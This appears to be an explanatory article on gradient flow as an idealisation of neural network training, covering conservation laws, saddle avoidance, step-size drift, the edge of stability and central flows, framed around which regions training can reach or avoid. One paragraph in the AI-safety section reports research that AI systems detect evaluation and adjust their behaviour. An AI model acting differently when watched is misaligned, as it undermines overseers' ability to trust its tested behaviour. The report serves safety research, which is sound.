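# Gradient flow as a model of neural network training: what it can show about the regions that training reaches or avoids

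## What is gradient flow, and what does it mean for training to reach or avoid a region?

Gradient flow is a mathematical idealisation of how a neural network learns. It replaces the many small, separate and usually noisy corrections of real training with a smooth curve that always moves in the direction that reduces a measure of the network's error fastest. Mathematicians know a good deal about where such curves go, so theorists of machine learning, and some writers on AI safety, use them to argue that training will end up in some region of the possible networks, or that it will never enter one. How much this proves about real training depends on the exact claim and on how closely the real corrections follow the curve.

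### Loss, weights and gradient descent

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a sentence turned into numbers, and returns an output. The output also depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. We write θ for the full list of weights. The loss L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over a collection of examples called the training set. For numerical outputs, a common choice is half the squared difference. Training is a search for weights that make the loss low.

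The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so its negative points straight downhill. Gradient descent takes a step that way, computes the slopes afresh at the new place, and repeats:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η ∇L(θ(k))

Here k is the step number and η is the step size, or learning rate, a positive number that the practitioner chooses. Each step requires a pass over the whole training set, which is slow when the set is large. *Notes on one-pass SGD for ACDL 2022* (Loureiro, 2022) describes the usual remedy, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the examples, called a minibatch. The estimate is correct on average but has some error at each step. SGD and its variants are among the most common training algorithms.

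### Parameter space and policy space

If each weight is a coordinate, a network with two weights is a point in a plane, and a network with a billion weights is a point in a billion-dimensional space. This space is called parameter space, and a training run is a path through it. Policy space is the set of all input-to-output behaviours. Each point in policy space is one complete behaviour, called a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy maps each situation to an action.

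Many weight settings can give the same policy. Suppose a network has two weights, a and w, and returns a·w·x for the input x. The settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1) all return the input unchanged, as does every other point on the curve aw = 1. Settings that give the same policy can also fill a much larger region than a curve. Suppose all inputs are positive and the network instead returns a·max(0, wx), where max(0, ·) is the ReLU used in many practical networks, which turns negative numbers into zero. The output is then zero whenever w is negative, whatever the value of a, so half of the plane of weights gives the same policy. Because a single point in policy space can correspond to half of parameter space, a statement about the size of a region in one space does not automatically hold in the other.

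### From steps to a curve

Make the step size smaller and take correspondingly more steps. In the limit the jagged path of gradient descent becomes a smooth curve, the solution of

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

The velocity of the weights at every moment equals minus the gradient. The time t is the running total of the step sizes, not clock time, so k steps of size η bring gradient descent to t = kη. Ten steps of size 0.1 and a hundred of size 0.01 both cover one unit of time.

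Gradient descent can also be derived from gradient flow. Euler's method, the most basic way to follow a differential equation on a computer, holds the velocity fixed for a short interval, moves in a straight line, then computes the velocity again. Applied to gradient flow with interval η, it is exactly gradient descent with step size η, which is the starting point of *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021). A single step misses the curve by an error of order η², which *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023) calls discretization drift. Covering a fixed stretch of time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the accumulated error is of order η. However, the constant multiplying η can be enormous, because on some losses early errors grow exponentially during training.

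SGD has the same limit. With very small steps, the weights hardly move while SGD processes many minibatches, so the errors in their gradient estimates average out. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to treat both algorithms with one equation, and *Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Continuous Time* (Latz, 2020) proves the corresponding result for a continuous-time version of SGD. At the step sizes people use in practice, some of the error remains.

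### One weight, worked through

Take a single weight x and the loss L = 5x². The slope is 10x and the curvature (the second derivative) is 10 everywhere. One step of gradient descent gives

x(k+1) = x(k) − η · 10x(k) = (1 − 10η) x(k)

so each step multiplies x by 1 − 10η. Gradient flow obeys dx/dt = −10x, whose solution is x(t) = x(0)·e^(−10t). Over a time equal to one step, it multiplies x by e^(−10η).

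| Step size | Descent multiplies x by | Flow, over the same time, multiplies x by | Behaviour of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.607 | converges from one side |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.150 | jumps across the minimum each step, but converges |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 0.122 | jumps across the minimum and diverges |

With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent approaches zero slightly faster than the flow does. The gap shrinks as the steps get smaller, as the theory predicts. In the time covered by one step of 0.05, ten steps of 0.005 multiply x by 0.599, and a hundred steps of 0.0005 multiply it by 0.606. With a step size of 0.21, gradient descent diverges. Starting from x = 1, where the loss is 5, ten steps take x to about 2.6 and the loss to about 34, while the flow converges to zero from every starting point.

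The boundary is at a step size of 0.2, which is 2 divided by the curvature. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) uses the same one-weight calculation to introduce the behaviour of real networks. In real networks, the curvature changes along the path, and gradient descent typically ends up hovering near this boundary without diverging. This regime is called the edge of stability.

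A claim about which regions training avoids can be true for gradient flow but false for gradient descent, even when descent converges. For example, gradient flow that starts at x = 1 never makes x negative, since e^(−10t) is always positive. Descent with step size 0.05 also keeps x positive. With step size 0.19, in the middle row of the table, the first step makes x negative, although descent still converges to the right answer and the loss falls at every step.

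### Why theorists use the flow anyway

Part of the answer is that calculus works on it. By the chain rule, the loss along the curve changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖²

which is never positive. The loss therefore never rises, whatever the network and whatever the data, whereas for gradient descent one has to show first that the steps were small enough. There is also no step size to tune, so the path depends only on the loss and the starting point. If the gradient varies smoothly enough, exactly one such curve leaves each starting point, though it may run off to infinity.

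These conveniences make results easier to prove. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* notes that proofs about discrete steps are often harder, and that they often borrow their idea from a continuous proof. Sometimes the flow can even be solved outright. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) study a model that fits a large array of numbers by a sum of products, and derive explicit formulas for its loss over time in several limiting cases. The formulas agree closely with their experiments.

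Gradient flow is not a fully realistic model of training. Elkabetz and Cohen, who are sympathetic to the method, call it "stylized" and point out that it leaves out how much computation training takes. That depends on the number of steps, and a continuous curve has no steps. They regarded the extent to which the flow represents gradient descent as an open question. Latz says, sensibly, that when the continuous system represents the algorithm well, results about one can sometimes improve our understanding of the other.

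### What a claim about a region has to specify

Control theorists, who study how to keep aircraft and vehicles out of dangerous states, have a precise form for questions of this kind. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) gives a current version. The problem specifies a target set, a separate set to avoid, a time horizon and a probability. The task is to find all starting states from which some way of steering the system gets it to the target within the horizon, without first entering the set to avoid, with more than the specified probability. Training isn't steered once the developer has chosen the data, the loss and the step size, but the rest of the definition carries over. A reach claim is that training from stated starting points enters a stated region, or comes within a stated distance of it. An avoid claim is that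 it stays out of a stated region.

The details can reverse the verdict even on a very simple landscape. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, use the loss

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2

which has two minima, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a saddle point between them at (0, 0). A saddle point resembles the top of a mountain pass: the ground is level there, rises in some directions and falls in others. Under gradient flow, dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = y − y³. Consider the claim that training gets at least halfway from the saddle to a minimum, in the sense that y reaches ½ or −½.

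The claim is true for almost all starting points, but not for all of them. If y starts at exactly 0, it stays there, and the flow moves along the x-axis into the saddle. From anywhere else, y moves towards 1 or −1. The x-axis has no area in the plane (it has measure zero), so a random start misses it with probability one.

Now add a time limit of 5. Solving the equation for y gives

y(t)² = 1 / (1 + (1/y(0)² − 1)·e^(−2t))

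and from this it follows that a start with y between about −0.0039 and 0.0039 does not get halfway in time. That strip is thin, but it has an area, so the claim about almost all starting points is false again. Draw the starting value of y evenly from between −1 and 1, and the claim holds with probability 0.996. Someone who had asked for 99% would be satisfied.

Whether training counts as reaching a minimum also depends on the tolerance. Gradient flow can approach a minimum but cannot arrive at one in finite time unless it starts there. From almost all starting points, though, it eventually comes within 0.01 of a minimum.

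In two dimensions, 0.4% of the starting points failed to reach a minimum within the time limit, but in many dimensions all of them can fail. Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start, with a suitably small step size, has probability zero of converging to any given saddle point that has a direction of strictly negative curvature. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, construct a smooth loss in d variables on which descent must pass d saddles in sequence. It arrives closer to each saddle than to the one before, so each takes longer to leave by a constant factor. From starting points spread evenly over a cube, descent stays a fixed distance away from every minimum, with probability one, for a number of steps exponential in d. Occasional random perturbations remove this delay. The two results are consistent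 because descent on this loss does reach a minimum from almost every start, but when d is large it needs more steps than any practical budget allows.

The same qualifications apply to claims about neural networks. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) studies networks with no ReLU or other nonlinearity between layers, and proves convergence to a global minimum "for almost all initializations". That qualifier comes from a saddle-avoidance theorem like that of Lee and colleagues, which by itself gives no bound on how long training can take.

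It also matters whether training only passes through the region or ends there. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) treats reaching a set at some point and being in it at the final time as separate problems. In the one-weight example at step size 0.19, a run from x = 1 has a negative x after every odd step and a positive x after every even step. A developer who keeps only the final weights cares about the last step, but one who deploys intermediate versions has to care about the earlier steps too.

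The region can be a set of parameter settings or a set of policies, which are the functions those settings produce. If a run of the a·w·x network ends at (1, 1), it has reached the policy "return the input" but not the setting (2, ½), which produces the same policy. Reaching a policy is therefore easier than reaching one particular setting that produces it. Avoiding a policy is harder than avoiding one such setting, because training must stay away from every setting that produces the policy, including any that the person making the claim never considered. Published arguments sometimes mix the two spaces. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), for example, defines a set of safe policies and then assigns it a volume in parameter space.

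### Why AI safety arguments make such claims

Safety researchers would like to predict what training can produce. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) stress settings in which failures are serious, hard to detect in advance or amplified by wide deployment. They also cite evidence that AI systems have begun to detect when someone is evaluating them and to adjust their behaviour, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A sound claim about the training process would also cover situations that no tester thought to try. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to output a dangerous system, and others ask whether it can find a safe one. Harm depends on what a system does, so the regions in these questions are sets of policies, whereas gradient flow is an equation for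 how weights move.

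## Which regions can gradient flow itself never reach?

The equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) keeps gradient flow out of some regions whatever the network. Gradient flow cannot reach others because of how the network's weights combine to produce the output. In both cases, it matters whether the exclusion holds for every starting point and for all time, for all starting points outside a set of measure zero, or only up to a certain time.

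*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) starts from the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem. If the loss has continuous second derivatives, the theorem implies that exactly one trajectory passes through each point, so trajectories never cross or merge. A stationary point, where the gradient is zero, is a complete trajectory on its own, so no other trajectory can reach it in finite time. This exclusion is of little use, because it no longer holds when the target is a small neighbourhood of the point rather than the point itself.

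The rule that trajectories can't cross is a serious restriction in a plane, because a curve can divide a plane in two. In a billion dimensions, trajectories can go around one another, and closing off a region takes a surface with one dimension fewer than the space.

### Surfaces that the flow cannot cross

Nagumo's condition, named after the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, is the test for such a surface. Take a closed region with a smooth boundary. If at every boundary point the velocity points inward or along the boundary, no trajectory that starts in the region ever leaves it. For a region where some function g is at most zero, the condition reads

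∇g · ∇L ≥ 0 wherever g = 0

In words, moving downhill on the loss must not increase g at the boundary.

The a·w·x network makes a good test case. Train it on a single example, in which the input 1 should give the output 1. The loss is L = (aw − 1)²/2, and the flow is

da/dt = (1 − aw)w,  dw/dt = (1 − aw)a

In the quadrant where neither weight is negative, the velocity of a is w on the edge a = 0, and the velocity of w is a on the edge w = 0. Neither velocity is negative there, so we know without solving the equations that if both weights start positive, neither ever becomes negative. The same argument fails for the neighbouring quadrant, where a is positive and w is negative, because the velocity of w on the edge w = 0 is again a, which now points out of the quadrant.

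If the condition holds along the whole boundary, no run that starts inside the region can leave it. In a billion dimensions, that boundary is a surface of a billion minus one dimensions, and spot checks cannot show that the condition holds everywhere on it. If the velocity points outward at one unchecked point, it also does so on a patch around that point, and a set of starting points with positive volume leaves through the patch. Whether the condition holds can also depend on the training data. If the desired output in the example is −1 instead of 1, the velocities on the edges of the positive quadrant reverse and runs can leave it.

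The condition holds automatically for some functions, including the loss. If g is the loss minus its starting value, then ∇g · ∇L = ‖∇L‖² ≥ 0, so the flow stays where the loss is at most its starting value. Because the flow moves continuously, it also stays in the connected part of that set that contains the start, and so it can never cross a barrier higher than its starting loss. From (2, 0.1), where the loss is 0.32, it cannot reach the minimum at (−1, −1), because a would have to pass through zero, where the loss is 0.5. This argument does not rule out the minimum at (1, 1), because a path on which the loss never exceeds 0.32 connects it to the start.

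This exclusion is also absolute, but it probably rules out little in large networks. A network with random weights usually starts with a high loss, so few barriers rise above it. The bound tightens as the loss falls, but how much it rules out then depends on whether the low-loss regions are separate. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) cites experiments by several groups in which simple curves, and sometimes straight lines, connect low-loss settings of a network.

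### What weakens for ReLU networks

ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness assumption. The slope of max(0, z) jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so the loss has kinks where it has no single gradient. At a kink, theorists let the velocity be the negative of any member of the Clarke subdifferential, the set that contains the gradients from the different sides of the kink and all their weighted averages. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, point out that a solution always exists under this rule but may not be unique.

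Two losses in a single weight x show the problem. With the loss |x|, runs from 1 and −1 both move towards 0 at unit speed. They reach this minimum in finite time, at time 1, and stay there, so the two runs merge. With the loss −|x|, a run that starts at 0 may stay there for any length of time and then leave in either direction. Boursier and Flammarion describe similar behaviour in a ReLU neuron whose incoming weights have all reached zero. They rule this out by assuming that such a neuron stays at zero. This generally holds in practice because common software sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0.

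So non-crossing can fail, and so can the rule about finite-time arrival, which depends on it. The chain rule still holds for these networks, so the loss still never rises. The conserved quantities described next also stay conserved despite the kinks.

### A quantity that the flow conserves

In the two-weight example, the difference a² − w² never changes along the flow:

d(a² − w²)/dt = 2a · da/dt − 2w · dw/dt = 2(1 − aw)aw − 2(1 − aw)aw = 0

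At (2, 0.1) the difference is 4 − 0.01 = 3.99. The minima are the points where aw = 1, so the run must end where a² − 1/a² = 3.99, which gives a ≈ 2.06 and w ≈ 0.49. The point (1, 1) is an equally good minimum and gives the same policy, but its difference is 0, so the flow from (2, 0.1) can never reach it or even come close.

The same holds for any other single minimum. Only starts with the same value of a² − w² as that minimum can lead to it, and those starts form a curve, which has measure zero. Almost every start therefore misses a given minimum, even though almost every start reaches some minimum.

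In policy space the picture is different. Here a policy is just the product p = aw, and if c stands for the conserved difference, the flow of the policy is

dp/dt = (1 − p)·√(c² + 4p²)

The square root is a² + w², written in terms of c and p. As long as c is not zero, p moves towards 1 from any starting point, and c affects only the speed. At p = 0.2, p moves ten times faster from (2, 0.1) than from a start with two equal weights. Marcotte and colleagues show that one can rewrite the flow of some simple networks as a flow of the product alone, whose speed and direction depend on the initial weights. If c is exactly zero, the square root vanishes at p = 0, so a run that starts with negative p stops at zero and never reaches 1.

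The conserved quantity comes from a symmetry. Multiplying a by a positive number and dividing w by the same number leaves the product aw unchanged, and therefore the loss. At (a, w), this rescaling moves the parameters in the direction (a, −w). The loss is constant along the rescaling, so the gradient flow moves at right angles to this direction. Since a² − w² changes fastest in the direction (a, −w), the flow keeps a² − w² constant. Marcotte and colleagues compare this to Noether's theorem, which derives the conservation laws of physics from symmetries.

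The argument doesn't depend on the desired output, so the conserved quantity, unlike the edges of the positive quadrant, restricts the flow in the same way for every training set. The quantity stays conserved even if the training set changes partway through training, as when a developer fine-tunes a network on new data.

### Layer balance in larger networks

Multiplying a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Gradient flow therefore conserves, for each hidden neuron, the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights. If all the weights start small, these differences stay small, so a layer's weights can grow large only if those of its neighbouring layers do too.

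Linear networks, which have no ReLUs, conserve more, because their neurons can mix as well as rescale without changing the output. If W₁ is the matrix of weights into a hidden layer and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it, the whole matrix

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ

stays constant. For a layer of n neurons this gives n(n + 1)/2 conserved numbers, not all of them independent in general, against n for a ReLU layer.

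Marcotte and colleagues prove that two-layer networks without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input) have no further laws, meaning that no other independent quantity stays constant for every starting point and every training set. Their computations suggest the same for deeper networks, but they have no proof. So the laws restrict only a few of the directions in which the weights can move. For example, a ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights and only 100 laws.

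*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the analysis to the components of modern networks. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. This addition does not change how the output responds to changes in the weights, so the block has the same conservation laws with or without it. A convolutional block, which slides small filters across an image, has one law for each hidden channel. The conserved quantity is again the difference between the sum of the squared outgoing weights and the sum of the squared incoming weights.

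Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain attention layers, which determine how much each part of the input should draw on every other part. An attention layer has matrices Q, K, V and O, and the flow conserves QQᵀ − KKᵀ and VVᵀ − OOᵀ. If Q and K each have 64 rows and 768 columns, they contain 98,304 weights in total, and conserving QQᵀ − KKᵀ fixes 2,080 numbers. The paper proves that this list of conservation laws is complete for a layer with a single attention head. Practical transformers use several heads in parallel. They also contain normalisation layers, which the analysis leaves out. With several heads, the laws hold for each head, but whether there are others is an open problem.

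All these exclusions are absolute under the exact flow, but finite steps and minibatch noise both weaken them. Weight decay, a common addition to training that constantly shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, removes them even under the exact flow. Marcotte and colleagues prove a general result which implies that, with weight decay of constant strength λ, each difference of squares decays as e^(−2λt). In the two-weight example with λ = 0.01, the run from (2, 0.1) first drops into the valley and then moves slowly along it. After about 300 units of time, the difference has fallen from 3.99 to 0.01, and the run approaches (0.995, 0.995). Without weight decay, the flow from the same start could never have come near that point.

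### When the accessible settings fall into separate pieces

In shallow ReLU networks, conserved values alone do not exclude any policies. Nurisso and colleagues show that, apart from degenerate cases, rescaling can give a setting any chosen conserved values without changing its policy. So every policy the network can produce has a setting with the same conserved values as the starting point. But the flow may be unable to reach such a setting, because the settings with those values can form several disconnected pieces.

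The two-weight example shows this. Starting from (2, 0.1), a² = 3.99 + w² throughout the flow, so |a| never falls below about 2. Because a starts positive and cannot pass through zero, it stays positive. The incoming weight w can change sign. From (2, −0.1), the flow takes w through zero and reaches the same minimum at (2.06, 0.49).

Nurisso and colleagues generalise this to networks with one hidden layer, several inputs and a single output. If a neuron's outgoing weight starts out larger in absolute value than the length of its vector of incoming weights, the outgoing weight can never change sign. They call such neurons pathological. If the vector of incoming weights is larger, the outgoing weight can pass through zero. With two inputs, the set of weights that a neuron may take is a surface, which has two separate sheets when the outgoing weight is larger and is connected when the incoming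 vector is larger.

Each pathological neuron doubles the number of pieces, so ten of them split the accessible set into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, but most of these are copies of one another. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the policy unchanged, so only the number of pathological neurons with a positive outgoing weight matters. That number can be anything from 0 to 10, which leaves 11 pieces that differ in more than the order and scale of their neurons.

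The splitting depends on the network having a single output. With two or more inputs and two or more outputs, one outgoing weight of a neuron can pass through zero while another grows to keep the sum of squares large enough, so the accessible set stays in one piece.

Gradient flow may be unable to cross from one part of a set to another even when the set is connected. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are exactly balanced, its surface is a double cone whose two halves meet where all the neuron's weights are zero. The neuron would have to pass through that point to change the sign of its outgoing weight, but it cannot get there in finite time because its velocity shrinks along with its weights.

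Nurisso and colleagues give an example in which the exclusion affects policies. A network with two hidden neurons has to learn the function −(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, so the correct outputs are never positive. If both neurons are pathological and start with positive outgoing weights, the network can never produce a negative output, and its best available policy is to output zero everywhere. In their experiment, which used gradient descent with small steps to imitate the flow, this network fitted the function poorly. The network learned the function when one of the two neurons was free to change sign.

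They also trained networks with two to nine hidden neurons to classify breast tumours, using 100 random starts for each combination of network size and number of pathological neurons. On average, the loss on new data was lower when more neurons were free to change sign, regardless of their share of the total.

Under these assumptions, a flow that starts in one piece can never reach another, whatever the training data. This exclusion does harm only when every good policy needs more outgoing weights of one sign than the start can supply, which becomes less likely as a network gets wider. Pathological neurons are also rare in large networks. Under Kaiming initialisation, a common way to choose random starting weights, the paper's formula gives a probability of about 60% that a network with two inputs and ten hidden neurons has at least one. With thirty inputs the probability is about 3.5%, and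 with thirty inputs and a hundred hidden neurons it is negligible. The result is therefore a weak general limit on what training can find. It is mainly useful as a clear case in which the starting weights alone put a policy permanently out of reach.

### Why almost every start avoids saddles

Gradient flow can converge to saddle points, but only from a set of starts with measure zero. The two-weight example has a saddle at (0, 0), where the loss is 0.5. If w = −a at the start, the weights stay on this line and both shrink to zero. From any start off this line, the flow reaches a minimum. The line is the stable manifold of the saddle, the set of starts that converge to it.

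Lee and colleagues prove their theorem about gradient descent by generalising this picture. A strict saddle has at least one direction of strictly negative curvature, and close to the saddle the slightest displacement in such a direction grows. The runs that stay nearby forever therefore all lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space. Any run that converges to the saddle must eventually be on this surface, so we can find all the starts that lead there by tracing the surface back one step, two steps, and so on. If the step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, the set of starts found at each stage has measure zero, and so does the union of these sets.

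Gradient descent has such an inverse if the step size is less than 1 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. Gradient flow needs no such condition because its trajectories do not cross, so one can always trace them backwards. The same argument therefore applies directly.

Later papers widen the result. Lee and colleagues assume that the curvature has an upper limit, but the y⁴ term in their own example with two minima violates this. Their result for the whole set of saddles also assumes that there are at most countably many saddles. Neural networks often violate this second assumption, because rescaling neurons can turn a single saddle into a continuous family. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers saddles that are not isolated and losses with unlimited curvature. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several other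 algorithms, including block coordinate descent, which updates one group of weights at a time.

Gradient flow avoids saddles from almost every starting point because it pushes nearby runs away from them in at least one direction. Having measure zero is not enough alone to keep the flow away from a set, since the curve of minima aw = 1 also has measure zero and almost every run ends on it.

The conclusion can fail without strictly negative curvature. The loss x² + y³ has a stationary point at (0, 0) that is not a minimum, and the flow converges to it from every start in the half-plane y > 0. Neural networks have such flat stationary points too. For a chain of three weights with loss (abc − 1)²/2, all second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the theorem about strict saddles does not apply there. But the flow conserves a² − b² and b² − c², which are both zero at the origin. It can therefore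 converge to the origin only from starts at which all three weights have the same absolute value, and these starts have measure zero.

These theorems also don't cover losses with kinks, because they assume a smooth loss. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple training set on which a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with small initial weights converges to a stationary point that is not a global minimum, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited time. While the weights are still small, the neurons turn towards a few directions that the data determine, so in this example the network loses the variety of directions it needs to fit the data.

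### Avoidance can take a very long time

How long a run stays near a saddle depends on how close it starts to the stable manifold. Suppose the curvature in the downward direction is −μ. Close to the saddle, a displacement in that direction grows as e^(μt), so a run that starts a small distance δ from the stable manifold takes about (1/μ)·ln(1/δ) to get away. In the two-weight example, the flow from (1, −0.999) takes about 7.3 units of time to bring the product aw up to ½. From (1, −0.999999) it takes about 14.2, so starting a thousand times closer to the line only about doubles the time. Because the delay grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, a random start rarely leads to a long delay when there is a single saddle.

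A sequence of saddles can delay the run much longer than a single saddle, as in the construction by Du and colleagues. At each saddle, the loss curves downwards in one direction of escape, with curvature μ, and upwards in the directions the run will later escape along, with curvature ν. The displacements in those later directions shrink as e^(−νt) while the run stays near the saddle. If the run has spent a total time T at the saddles, it reaches the next one with a displacement of about e^(−νT) and takes about (ν/μ)·T to leave. Each further saddle thus multiplies the total time by about 1 + ν/μ. If ν is twice μ, the total triples each time, and after twenty saddles it is more than a billion times the time spent at the first. The regions beyond the saddles are out of reach only until that time has passed.

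Small initial weights can also lead a run past several saddles. *Deep Learning Theory Through the Lens of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, 2024) studies two-layer linear networks in which each hidden neuron handles one input. As the initial weights shrink to zero, the flow's path approaches a sequence of moves between saddles, and the network learns its coordinates incrementally. If a developer stops such a run at an intermediate saddle, the network has learned only some of the coordinates, even though the flow would almost certainly have moved on.

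## How does a finite step size change where training can go?

The exclusions in the previous section hold for the exact curve of gradient flow, which gradient descent only approximates. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the sharpness, which is the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves upwards most strongly (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives). Gradient descent usually stays close to the flow while the sharpness is well below 2 divided by the step size. Above that threshold, gradient descent oscillates, leaves the flow's path, and can settle in places that the flow can never reach.

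### How far descent can drift from the flow

Elkabetz and Cohen apply a standard theorem about the errors of numerical methods. Suppose that near the flow's path no curvature exceeds β in absolute value, no gradient is longer than γ, and the most negative curvature is −m. If descent and the flow start at the same point, the distance between them at time t is at most

ηβγ · (e^(mt) − 1)/m

The factor ηβγ bounds the gradient error within a single step. Gradient descent uses the gradient from the start of the step throughout. The weights move by at most ηγ during the step, so by the end that gradient is wrong by at most β times this distance. The exponential factor appears because negative curvature drives nearby points apart, as on the two sides of a ridge, which magnifies earlier errors.

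Because the bound grows exponentially with time, it guarantees a close match only for very small steps. If β, γ and m are all 1, it guarantees that descent stays within 0.01 of the flow up to time 10 only for step sizes below about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which means 22 million steps. Up to time 20, the same guarantee requires about a trillion steps. Without negative curvature, the bound grows only in proportion to t, and if every curvature is at least some positive μ, it never exceeds ηβγ/μ. Elkabetz and Cohen also construct a loss on which descent leaves the flow exponentially fast, so no bound that holds for all losses can avoid exponential growth.

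Neural networks seem to behave much better than this worst case. For networks that start with small weights, Elkabetz and Cohen show that the curvature along the flow's path is far less negative than at arbitrary points. Layer balance keeps the layers similar in size, and in deep networks the limit on negative curvature depends mainly on the size of the smallest layer and the remaining training error. Because the weights are small early in training and the error is small late in training, the curvature can be only mildly negative in both periods. They use this result to prove that gradient descent on a deep linear network with one output reaches a global minimum with probability one from random starts that are small and exactly balanced.

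The theorem still requires extremely small steps, of at most about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for three layers, even with the most favourable start. Elkabetz and Cohen trained small networks to classify handwritten digits with a step size of 0.001, then repeated the runs with steps 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller. At matching times, the loss and the weights hardly differed, and no one has explained why they agreed so closely.

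However, these experiments cover only one regime. At a step size of 0.001, the stability threshold is a sharpness of 2,000, which these small networks probably never approached.

### What happens at the threshold

The threshold also appears in a standard inequality, which Regis and Chewi (2026) restate in *Rod Flow*. If the curvature never exceeds S, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least

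η(1 − ηS/2)‖∇L‖²

This is the discrete counterpart of the rule that the loss never rises along the flow. The guarantee no longer holds once S reaches 2/η. In the one-weight example, descent diverges when S exceeds 2/η, so one might expect S to stay below that value in successful training runs.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with gradient descent on the whole training set and measured the sharpness along the way. The sharpness typically rose to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered just above that value. The loss went up and down over short stretches but fell over long ones. Descent did not diverge, stall, or jump to a flatter region and stay there, which are the three outcomes the paper considers possible at the threshold.

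They also lowered the step size partway through a run, which raises the threshold. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold. The old step size had therefore been limiting the sharpness.

In later work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image-processing model, on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. The step size was 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness rose early in training, as it tends to do in neural networks for reasons that remain unexplained, and crossed 200 at around step 2,900. Descent began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, moving a little further each time, until the loss started to rise. The sharpness then fell abruptly below 200, the oscillation died down, and the sharpness began to climb again. By about step 3,600 a second direction had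 reached the threshold, and descent oscillated along both.

The sudden fall in sharpness is what prevents divergence. Cohen and colleagues credit the explanation to Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), who expanded the loss to third order, one order further than optimisation theory usually goes. Let θ̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the direction of greatest curvature, and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

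∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xS·u + ½x²·∇S(θ̄)

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second pushes the weights back across the centre, and if the sharpness S exceeds 2/η, they land further out on the other side. This term changes sign at every crossing, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The third term contains x², which is positive on both sides, so it does not cancel. It points toward higher sharpness, and descent moves against it, so each step also includes a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness, of size ½ηx². This has almost no effect while x is tiny, but it grows as x² and eventually brings the sharpness back below 2/η.

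### A flow for the average path

The exact oscillations are hard to predict, and with several unstable directions they are often chaotic. The average path turns out to be much simpler. Cohen and colleagues average the expansion above over the oscillation. The term with x vanishes and x² becomes a variance, σ², so the averaged weights obey

dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S

The variance is still unknown, but only one value keeps the sharpness constant at 2/η, as the experiments require. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate ∇S · dθ/dt. Setting this to zero gives

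σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖²

The result is the central flow. If the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow. If the sharpness is at 2/η and gradient flow would raise it, the extra term removes exactly the part of the motion that would do so. The path then moves along the boundary of the stable region, which is the set of weights where the sharpness is at most 2/η. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, the path leaves the boundary and follows gradient flow again. If several directions are at the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and finding it requires solving a small optimisation problem numerically at each moment.

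If we measure time as the running total of the step sizes, the step size affects the path of the central flow only by determining the stable region. A larger step size confines training to a smaller region of weight space.

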